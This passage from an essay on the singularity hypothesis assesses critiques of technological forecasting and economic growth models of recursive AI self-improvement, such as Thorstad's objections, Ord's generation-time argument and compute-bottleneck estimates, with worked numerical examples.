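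In *Transhumanism: Threat or Menace?* (Metanexus), LaTorra objected that Pickering had admitted knowing almost nothing about the movement before the organizers invited him to speak, and that he cited only one secondary source on it. Pickering defined transhumanists by uploading even though he suspected they had no single position. Many of them instead want long-lived biological bodies with implants. LaTorra added that transhumanists can hope for very long lives but never guaranteed immortality, since someone who has lived ten billion years could still die in the next hour. Pickering had also written that transhumanists would like to eliminate meditation, trance and similar practices. LaTorra, a Zen priest and transhumanist, offered himself as a counterexample.

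LaTorra found an "ironic agreement" between them, because both want people to be free to become something new. He is right that Pickering's target was too broad, but they still disagree about uploading. LaTorra regards the self as a pattern and compares uploading to copying a data file from one computer to another. A copied file works because both computers handle it in the same way. Pickering argued that a brain in a body and a program in a computer would not handle a self in the same way, and LaTorra's comparison holds only if they would.

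### Robots since 2008

Ihde also used the robots of his day to show the limits of design. He wrote that no robot moved as gracefully as an insect, let alone an upright human playing tennis. In his view, beetles crossed rough ground better than robots, and bumblebees far outperformed the Predator drone. He did see progress where engineers had replaced central planning of every movement with simpler, insect-like reactions, a change he credited partly to Dreyfus.

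These remarks are the most dated part of the essay. In 2021 Boston Dynamics showed two-legged robots running an obstacle course and doing backflips. The next year, researchers in Zurich reported that a four-legged robot had hiked up a Swiss mountain path over roots, steps and loose ground. In 2023 an autonomous drone outraced three champion human pilots, and by 2025 a humanoid robot at Berkeley could keep up long table-tennis rallies with a person. Insects still have some advantages. A bumblebee, for example, carries its own fuel, whereas robots its size have mostly flown on power from a wire.

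The way engineers achieved this fits Ihde's theory better than his examples. The researchers in Zurich had a program learn to walk by trial and error in simulation, then transferred what it had learned to the real machine, so nobody had to write out how the robot should place its feet on every kind of ground. This was a kind of dance of agency, but mostly between a program and simulated terrain, and far faster than a person could have run the trials. Ihde was right that designers cannot plan everything in advance, but wrong if he thought this would keep robots clumsy for long.

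### What artificial limbs give and take away

Ihde uses artificial limbs and other replacement parts to show what real cyborgs are like. The wearer of a modern hydraulic leg cannot feel hot pavement as a bare foot does, but may notice a slippery surface even more keenly. Ihde's own digital hearing aids could not suppress the noise of a dinner party, and music no longer sounded as he remembered it. Some devices do better by not imitating the body. The athlete Aimee Mullins, who was born without fibula bones and lost her lower legs at the age of one, learned to use springs that favour speed. The runner Oscar Pistorius, who used similar legs, was nearly as fast as runners with natural ones. Implants also wear out, and surgeons must cut away more bone each time they replace a hip or knee, which leaves less for the next operation.

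Several of Ihde's details are out of date. He wrote that officials had denied Pistorius entry to the Olympics, but Pistorius ran in the 2012 Games. Ihde expected metal and plastic joints to need replacing every seven or more years, but by 2019 researchers estimated that more than half of hip replacements last 25 years. Experimental prosthetic legs can also return some sensation by stimulating nerves. These improvements reduce the trade-off but do not remove it.

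More disputes little in this part of the essay. He says transhumanists generally consider the cyborg a primitive and unhelpful concept and want people to be free to alter their bodies by their own standards. The case is most useful against Kurzweil's expectation that people will merge with their machines, because a brain implant would presumably also strengthen some abilities at the expense of others. It has little bearing on Good's machine, which would not be attached to a person.

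### Why 1,500 predictions are not 1,500 coin tosses

Ihde begins his case against prediction with famous mistakes. Lord Kelvin said in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible, and in 1977 the computer executive Ken Olson saw no reason for anyone to want a computer at home. Others promised an atomic car that would go 500,000 miles without refuelling, or praised asbestos as a decorating material. Most of these examples come from *The Follies of Science*, a book that set out to collect such mistakes, so they don't show how often predictions fail. Kelvin and Olson are also poor examples for a sceptic to use, since both wrongly predicted that something would not happen.

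A different selection of forecasts would leave a different impression. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, judged about 80 percent of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) at least partly right. Wells foresaw that most people would travel in independent road vehicles, though he put the future of the aeroplane in a footnote.

Ihde's best evidence is a survey of 1,500 predictions about technology made from 1890 to 1940, fewer than a third of which came true. He found it in *Technology Matters*, a 2006 book by the historian David Nye. When critics told Ihde that these were pretty good odds, he answered that a penny toss is right half the time. More objected that a coin has only two sides, while a technology can develop in countless ways.

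More is right, and a calculation shows why. Suppose exactly 500 of the 1,500 predictions came true. Now let someone go through the same list and toss a coin for each item, predicting that it will happen if the coin lands heads. On average, the results would be:

| Coin's prediction | Came true | Did not come true |
|---|---|---|
| It will happen | 250 | 500 |
| It will not happen | 250 | 500 |

The coin is right 750 times out of 1,500, which is Ihde's 50 percent. But 500 of those right answers are predictions that something will *not* happen, and the forecasters got no credit for the inventions they never predicted. Of the coin's 750 predictions that something will happen, only 250, or one third, come true. The coin therefore does no better than the forecasters when both are judged only on predictions that something will happen, which is the comparison Ihde needs.

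Comparing forecasters with a coin toss overstates how well chance would do, because the coin toss starts with a list of possibilities that somebody else wrote. Most of the skill may lie in thinking of the possibility at all. A random choice among twenty equally likely ways of powering a car would be right 5 percent of the time, so a forecaster who was right one third of the time would be impressive. But More doesn't say what the chance rate was for these predictions, and some may have been easy. People can often forecast well by assuming that nothing will change. *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, a set of lecture notes from Clemson University on Nye's book, mentions a Harvard professor in the 1970s who beat the weather bureau by predicting each day that the weather would stay the same.

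The figure still shows that most of the predictions were wrong. Someone who knew nothing else about a prediction would have done well to bet against it at even odds. Whether the forecasters were overconfident depends on how sure they were. If they thought each prediction was 90 percent likely, they should have expected 1,350 successes, but only 500 occurred. If they offered the predictions as interesting possibilities, a success rate of one third might be about right.

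A later list shows overconfidence more clearly. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Open Philanthropy, an American funding organization, reports that they apparently expected 90 to 95 percent of them to occur. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that experts judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Accuracy varied greatly by field, and about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct. This helps the case of singularity writers, who also forecast mainly about computers, but a field's good record in one period does not guarantee a good record in the next.

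*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) studied American predictions from the same years as Nye's survey and may have been its source. Wise found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped only weakly, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Forecasters were also significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than the technologies themselves. This last finding supports Ihde better than the coin comparison does, because his main worry is about uses and consequences. He gives the example of home security systems. Police answered 157,000 calls from them, of which only 3,000 were genuine, and this took up the time of 58 officers who might otherwise have been preventing crime.

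### Kurzweil's record

More wrote in 2009 that Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts of specific trends had turned out rather well. Kurzweil had made his predictions for that year a decade earlier, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong had volunteers judge 172 of them. One group's assessments were 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group's were harsher, at 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Kurzweil's own count was 127 correct out of 147, or 86 percent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself. Like More, he thought even 30 percent was far above chance, because these were not yes-or-no bets.

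Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers judged 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true and 52 percent false, with the rest weakly false or undecided. For instance, he expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images realistic enough to make people think the caller was in the room. Some of the failed predictions may still come true, but his timing would still have been wrong, and timing matters because he also gave a date for the singularity.

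Successes are harder to count than these percentages suggest. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, although hardly anyone would have doubted the second. Predictions can also depend on one another. Forecasting faster chips in laptops, phones and supercomputers is closer to making one prediction than three. Many of the 1,500 predictions may overlap in this way, so they cannot be treated as 1,500 separate tests of anyone's judgement.

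More also argues that the purpose of forecasting is to prepare for several possible futures, not to predict one with pinpoint accuracy. He recommends different tools for different levels of uncertainty. A business that faces one likely outcome can calculate its present value, while one that faces a few distinct outcomes can plan for each. When the range of possibilities has no limits, forecasters can only look to analogies and earlier cases and try to make their plans resilient. This is a sensible defence of forecasting, but it doesn't defend writers who call one future inevitable. It also allows for Ihde's method, because a singularity is by definition an event that people cannot see beyond. That puts it at More's highest level of uncertainty, where the tools he recommends include earlier cases.

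More ends up closer to the critics than his tone suggests. His biggest complaint about many transhumanists, including Kurzweil, is that they think too much about technology and too little about economics, politics and psychology. He suggests that Ihde should have written about an "Idol of Technocentrism" instead.

### Exponential curves and S-curves

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on curves, and much of the argument over the forecasts concerns the shape of those curves. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who disagree about the future of AI often disagree more about history than about AI. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Transformationalists differ over whether this change is inevitable or only likely. Some skeptics make long-range predictions but dispute the rate of growth or the models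 behind it. Others think that nobody can meaningfully predict so far ahead, or that shorter-term predictions should come first.

Their main example is a long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of the data for *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis says that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit, so its growth follows an S-curve and levels off. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks each new one starts a steeper curve, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He replied to Modis that they differed only over how long the levelling off would take.

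A simple S-curve shows why data alone may not settle this. Suppose something starts at a size of 1 and at first doubles in almost every period, but can never exceed a limit K. Its size after t periods is

K / [1 + (K − 1) / 2^t]

The table compares two such curves with endless doubling.

| Periods | Endless doubling | S-curve, limit 1,000 | S-curve, limit 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
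| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five periods, ordinary measurement errors would hide the difference between the three curves. After fifteen, the first S-curve has almost stopped rising, while the second still looks like endless doubling. To know which curve applies, a forecaster has to know the limit, which usually requires knowledge of the technology itself. An engineer can estimate how small a transistor can get, but nobody has a comparable estimate for "technology" as a whole.

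Sceptics can misuse S-curves too. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72 percent, an estimate he called notional. Fisher and Severini point out that the figure in the United States is now about 92 percent and still rising. This should have been an easy case, because a percentage of people cannot exceed 100. Human progress as a whole has no such built-in ceiling, so anyone who fits an S-curve to it has to assume the limit that the curve then predicts.

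Long-range extrapolation of this kind is older than computers. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal production, extended the pattern to human thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That year has passed, and the prediction was wrong. Adams's failure is a reason to be cautious about the method he shares with Kurzweil, though it doesn't refute Kurzweil, who used different data.

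Bostrom does not use such curves and relies partly on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini doubt that this avoids the problem. About 68 percent of those who answered came from conferences run by the pollsters, and people who already take the subject seriously are more likely to reply. If Wise's finding about expertise still holds, better sampling would help only a little.

Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must show that non-biological intelligence is possible, that long historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. These are fair demands to make of Kurzweil, but Good and Chalmers do not need the last two, because they argue from what a better designer could do. People can also directly test some of what machines do, and since the paper appeared, AI systems have done intellectual work that many sceptics expected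 to remain out of reach. Disagreement about their abilities therefore depends less on one's philosophy of history than it did then.

### Kasparov against a machine and its programmers

Ihde ends with contests between people and machines. In American legend, John Henry races a steam-powered machine at driving railway spikes, or in some versions at digging a tunnel. He wins narrowly and drops dead. Many people saw the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and IBM's computer Deep Blue as the same contest, except that the machine won. Ihde objects that Kasparov lost to a group of people together with their machine, because skilled programmers had written and refined the software and adjusted it between games.

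Ihde's account of the match corrects the popular one by giving Deep Blue's programmers part of the credit for its victory, but he doesn't apply the same reasoning to Kasparov. Kasparov also had helpers, and he had spent his life learning from other people's games and books. By that reasoning, his earlier victories belong partly to his trainers. The contest was between two groups, one of which had a computer that could examine about 200 million positions a second.

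The human share in computer chess has also shrunk since then. For some years after 1997, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. In 2017 the program AlphaZero started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and within hours was beating one of the strongest existing programs. People still designed AlphaZero's learning method, so Ihde could say that the group remains, though its members no longer needed to play chess well.

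Ihde's example from his own land in Vermont has the same weakness. He hired one man, who used a large excavator and other machines to clear trees from a meadow and orchard in a few days. Ihde estimates that a century earlier, a gang with horses and two-man saws would have taken about a month. He concludes that the machines changed the nature of the task rather than replacing the humans. That is true of the man with the excavator, but if a gang of six would have needed 30 days and he needed three, the machines replaced 177 of the 180 days of labour.

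The programmers who adjusted Deep Blue between games are the most important people in Ihde's story for the intelligence explosion. Good predicted that a machine would one day do the work of improving machines. People still did that work in the 1997 match, so the match cannot show whether he was right. Ihde's correction is still useful against anyone who cites the result as an early step towards self-improvement, because Deep Blue did not improve itself at all.

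### Precedents for a machine without precedent

A defender of the singularity can accept all of Ihde's cases and reply that they concern the wrong kind of machine, since no reactor, aeroplane or artificial leg ever designed its successor. The reply has some force, but this difference matters only if it affects whatever caused the earlier results. Nuclear power was expensive because of materials, safety and waste, and a superintelligent machine would still need materials and power. Flight took so long partly because people had to test their designs, and a machine would have to test its own, though perhaps much faster. The chess result, however, depended on programmers, whose work the new machine would take over. Flight is therefore better evidence about an intelligence explosion than chess.

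Kurzweil has less basis for this reply than Good does, because Kurzweil presents intelligent machines as the next stage of a very old pattern. If the past is a guide to the rate of progress, it should also be a guide to costs, delays and unplanned uses. Someone who says instead that nothing comparable has ever happened can't use history as evidence for the date either.

Selected cases can refute a general claim. One expensive power station, for example, shows that a technology can be physically possible without being cheap. But selected cases cannot show how often something happens, because the person choosing them decides what to leave out. The survey of 1,500 predictions is therefore better evidence than Ihde's list of follies, even though he misread its result. A survey of predictions about self-improving machines would be more relevant, but the dates for most of those predictions have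 not yet passed.

Ihde's distrust of prediction rests partly on a general argument as well as on his examples. In *Technology and Prognostic Predicaments* (1999), he argued that technologies are "multistable", meaning that the same device can settle into different uses with different effects. People built the telephone network for conversation, for example, and later used it to connect computers. If this is true of technology generally, forecasters will keep missing important uses however carefully they study the device. But the argument also applies to reassuring predictions about machines nobody has built yet, and Ihde made one himself. He ended his 2008 essay by saying that machines could replace humans only if humans were stupid enough to worship the idols they had made.

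## Mathematical models of growth and what they assume

Ihde's cases show how often people misjudge a technology, but not whether machines that design machines would keep improving. Researchers can study that question with growth models, which turn assumptions about research into equations. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the singularity in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which the journal *Philosophical Studies* published online in 2024. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, and doubts only the growth that singularity writers expect to follow.

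### Thorstad's five grounds for doubt

Thorstad's definition has three parts: the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows, the growth accelerates, and it continues until there is a break in human history. By then the machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and control what happens to people.

The definition is demanding because ordinary exponential growth can be slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even a quantity that doubles every two years needs 20 years to grow that much. Thorstad therefore thinks most advocates have hyperbolic growth in mind, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it became infinite in November 2026. When that month came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The curve had matched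 world population well for several decades, until growth slowed.

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would grow this way for long. The first is that a claim this unusual needs very strong evidence, and showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough.

Next, he argues that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, just as anglers first catch the fish near the surface. In the 1950s, each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept up with Moore's law by doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity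 fell eighteenfold.

His third reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If a program spends nine-tenths of its running time on steps that a designer can speed up and one-tenth on steps that nobody can, making the first group instantaneous makes the program only ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times faster overnight.

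Physical limits are the fourth. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits apply more to individual chips than to total computing capacity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, as companies install more and better chips. That growth needs money and electricity, so it will also reach a limit, but not necessarily soon.

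Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years.

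Walsh (2016), an AI researcher, had raised some of these doubts in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth in intelligence, because each improvement might be smaller than the last and intelligence might have limits. He also distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He pointed out that neural networks had learned to recognize speech without improving neural networks themselves. That was true in 2016, but AI systems now help to design better learning methods. His distinction still matters, because a system may be much better at doing a task than at improving its ability to do it.

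### Shrinking and growing returns

A simple calculation shows why the size of successive gains matters so much. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to a machine's score, and each later round adds 0.8 times as much as the round before: 10, 8, 6.4 and so on. The total can never pass

10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50

however many rounds follow. If each round instead adds 1.1 times as much as the one before, the total has no limit.

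| Rounds completed | Each gain 0.8 times the last | Each gain the same | Each gain 1.1 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.6 | 50 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 100 | 159 |
| 20 | 49.4 | 200 | 573 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 500 | 11,639 |

After five rounds the columns differ by less than a factor of two, so it may be as hard to tell them apart from early measurements as it is to tell an S-curve from endless doubling. The ratio might also change later.

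Diminishing returns of this kind rule out endless improvement, but they still allow a very large total gain. If the first gain were 1,000 points instead of 10, the shrinking series would level off at 5,000.

Chalmers's argument requires the ratio to stay high for many rounds, and he defends this assumption by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the first years of computing, before the easy improvements had been used up. A skeptic can accept that returns were excellent in the 1940s and still expect them to fall. Thorstad adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example concerns design skill, not intelligence.

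Thorstad examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting easy progress. Some describe plausible improvements, such as tidying up a simulated brain, giving a machine the Library of Congress to read or running it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no reason to think the gains would continue until the machine was superintelligent. He thinks other reasons, such as the idea that one clever insight might be enough, only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

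The last reason is historical. Bostrom imagined a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he said would be broadly in line with Moore's law combined with better software. If effort stays constant while capacity doubles, each added unit of capacity must be getting easier to produce, and growth becomes hyperbolic once the machine contributes effort of its own. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, since chip research needed 18 times as much by the end of the period, and concludes that progress was getting harder.

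Thorstad is right about the effort, but his conclusion depends on whether it is measured per doubling or per added transistor. Each doubling took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, but he defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each added unit. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip, and the number added each year, by about 3 million. Effort rose only eighteenfold, so each added transistor took about 165,000 times less of it. If chips had done the research themselves, and their effort had risen in step with their transistors, it would have risen 3 millionfold. An eighteenfold rise was enough to keep the pace steady, so growth would have sped up enormously.

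The Moore's law figures in Thorstad's second ground do little to weaken Bostrom's argument unless intelligence also lags far behind hardware. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not make it twice as good at research, but Thorstad makes that point separately, as his fifth ground.

### Researchers who multiply

Economists have a standard way to weigh harder ideas against a growing supply of researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord explains how recent writers apply it to AI. They start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

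dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth slows.

Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI systems can do research as well as people. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same computers. If C is the computing power available, then L = C × A, and the equation becomes

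dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth speeds up whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 percent, even though ideas are getting harder to find. If λ stays at 0.6 but β is 0.8, each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 13 percent.

This is the best reply to Thorstad's second ground. He says that even a slight decline in productivity becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds, but the number of researchers compounds too. The same reply applies when Fisher and Severini cite, against optimistic forecasters, a figure suggesting that research productivity across the economy may be halving every 13 years. Research effort has to double every 13 years to offset this, which is hard with human researchers, who take decades to educate, but much easier when the researchers are copies of a program.

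In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that past progress in AI software suggests the feedback from automating AI research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even without new hardware. They also identify possible ways around two obstacles: the months it takes to train a new system and the computing power that experiments use.

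Both sides could still be right, because they are discussing slightly different things. Ord points out that the model with copied researchers describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, not of intelligence. A million human-level artificial researchers would change the world, but none of them would meet Thorstad's definition, which requires being orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

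In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad said critics had offered some rival models, but that he more often met two other responses. Some people agreed that the hypothesis was too strong and moved to other arguments about the dangers of AI. Others defended a "weak" singularity hypothesis, without accelerating growth or machines far beyond humans, and said nobody had ever meant more than that. He regards this as backing away from a claim that people clearly did make.

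The complaint is fair to anyone who relied on Bostrom's 18-month curve, but less fair to readers of Good or Chalmers. Good said that machines would leave human intelligence far behind but gave no growth rate, and Chalmers allowed decades for each step. The discussion has included a moderate claim about rapid growth from the start.

Thorstad's burden of proof also depends on how much history one considers. Ord mentions a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in proportion to its size. Another burst of growth seems less extraordinary to someone who treats acceleration as normal. But von Foerster extrapolated the same pattern to infinity, and it broke down within decades, so it is poor support for confidence in either direction.

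### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI systems that do research need computers for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. A fixed stock of computers need not hold them back for long if extra thought can replace experiments, for instance by picking out the few worth running. But if every promising idea needs a large test, new ideas will have to wait until computers are free. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this limit one of the strongest objections to a software explosion and responds to it.

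Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which description is correct. They use a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another and zero when neither is any use without more of the other. In their model, φ plays the part of 1 − β above, and γ is the weight of computing power in research. The condition for an explosion depends on σ:

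| Thinking and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Replace each other easily (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 |
| Intermediate case (σ equal to 1) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Need each other (σ below 1) | φ > 1 |

The top condition holds exactly when λ exceeds β. The bottom one is far harder to meet, because φ above 1 would mean that each discovery speeds up later ones so strongly that human researchers alone could have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

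One study estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power can replace researchers, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by buying much more computing power per researcher, then it can presumably replace researchers. This reasoning gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion plausible.

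But the companies' best models also grew, so an experiment at a useful scale needed more computing than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the best models instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. The mathematical model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The same records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research requires a certain amount of computing or a certain number of large experiments.

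The data are also thin, with only 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used to train models. In the second calculation, this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error would drop out of the calculation, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was constant. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

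Much of the disagreement is therefore about the form of an equation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) combines cognitive labour and physical inputs in the intermediate way, and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 because about 70 percent of American spending on research and development goes on labour. With that formula, a million times as much thinking yields nearly 16,000 times as much research effort, even with no additional laboratories. If instead 30 percent of the time in every project is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up or skip, even infinitely fast thinking would make research only about 3.3 times faster. Economic data from ordinary times cannot easily show which model is right, because no company has ever had so much cognitive labour relative to its physical inputs.

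### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback loop is now, without choosing an equation for the whole process. They multiply three numbers: how much faster software improves when research effort grows, how much research effort rises with each gain in AI capability, and how much capability rises with better software. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if outside inputs such as people or computers don't grow.

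Software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so the first number is about 1. They put the last number at 6.5, using an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. From survey reports of a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity over 16 points, they calculate that each point has made research at most about 9 percent more productive. They conclude that AI progress had not crossed the threshold but that the loop was getting stronger.

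The margin is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when every part of the process is counted. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which 9 percent would already exceed. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the figure for those points would be about 17 percent. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the margin larger. The calculation is most useful for showing which facts would settle the matter. The companies hold most of these facts, such as how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI systems.

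Strong feedback today might also produce only a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use one unit of computing power. If AI reduces the second's use almost to zero, the total falls from two units to about one. Efficiency has then roughly doubled, and it will hardly rise further until someone improves the first process.

### Ord on the length of each round

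Most of these models treat improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because somebody has to design, train and test one system before it can help with the next. Ord asks what happens to the mathematics when each round takes time.

He begins with the continuous equation that many writers use:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A measures the capability of the AI system and k sets the speed. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, so its graph approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. This form makes it look as if any growth faster than exponential must end in a singularity.

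Ord shows that this is false. To reach infinity in a finite time, the times needed for all the successive gains must add up to a finite total. If A grows at the rate f(A), the condition is that the integral of 1/f(A), from the starting level to infinity, is finite. The rate f(A) = A log A fails this test, but A still grows faster than any exponential:

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

The following table starts three curves at 2. The speed of the last one is set so that it becomes infinite at time 5.

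| Time | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A log A | dA/dt = A² / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 168 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.1 million | 5 |
| 4 | 109 | 27 quadrillion | 10 |
| 5 | 297 | about 5 × 10^44 | infinite |

Only the last column contains a singularity, but its growth is the least dramatic of the three for most of the period. The lack of a vertical asymptote in the middle column would hardly reassure people living through that growth.

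In the continuous equations, this middle region is narrow, and a small change in f(A) moves the curve out of it. But it becomes the normal case when growth happens in rounds. If every round takes the same time, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so no singularity is possible, however fast the gains grow. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that a singularity requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that the gains add up to infinity.

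Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The first four rounds end at months 12, 18, 21 and 22.5, and infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months. If each round adds at least one point to the machine's score, the score is infinite at month 24. But if the gains shrink as in the earlier example, from 10 to 8 to 6.4, infinitely many rounds bring the score only to 50.

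A minimum length for each round rules out infinitely many rounds in a finite time, just as a three-month wait for each new chip would rule out Yudkowsky's infinite series of doublings. If no round can take less than one month, the fifth and every later round take a month each, and only five are complete by month 24. Even so, 41 rounds are complete within five years. After those 41 rounds, the machine is about 50 times as good as at the start if each round makes it 10 percent better, and more than 2 trillion times as good if each round doubles its ability.

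Any fixed minimum length for a round of improvement has the same effect, whether a month or a second, and Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips may take decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. He therefore considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over research, settle at a fast exponential rate once rounds could get no shorter, and level off as the AI systems neared some limit.

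Ord's result also limits what measurements can prove. If capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing that pattern forever would never produce a singularity. Whether one occurs depends on the whole future course of the process, so a figure such as Cunningham and colleagues' 15 percent can show that progress is accelerating now, but not whether it will reach a singularity.

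### What a single number leaves out

All these models represent the growing intelligence or technology as a single variable, as the philosophical critics would expect. Ord shares some of their suspicion of this. Chess ratings, one of Thorstad's examples of merely linear progress, are logarithms of a player's underlying strength. Each 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Thorstad's fifth ground therefore depends partly on which scale one considers natural. He can reply that singularity writers have never said which scale their argument needs.

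An infinite value on a measure can be unremarkable, as with Hutter's rescaled score. Ord's example is the average time a machine works between mistakes, which becomes infinite once the machine makes none, though it might still be unable to do anything harder. Cunningham and colleagues similarly show that the narrow skills that improve AI software could advance at an accelerating rate without the broad skills that most other work requires doing the same.

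Models with bottlenecks include some of the machinery that Bostrom's equation leaves out. His equation contains only effort and resistance, so a shortage of chips and a shortage of ideas look the same. To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu needed data on wages, rental prices for particular chips and the number of people each company employed. Their σ measures how far thinking can replace building and testing, a question that Simondon and Pickering raised without quantifying it.

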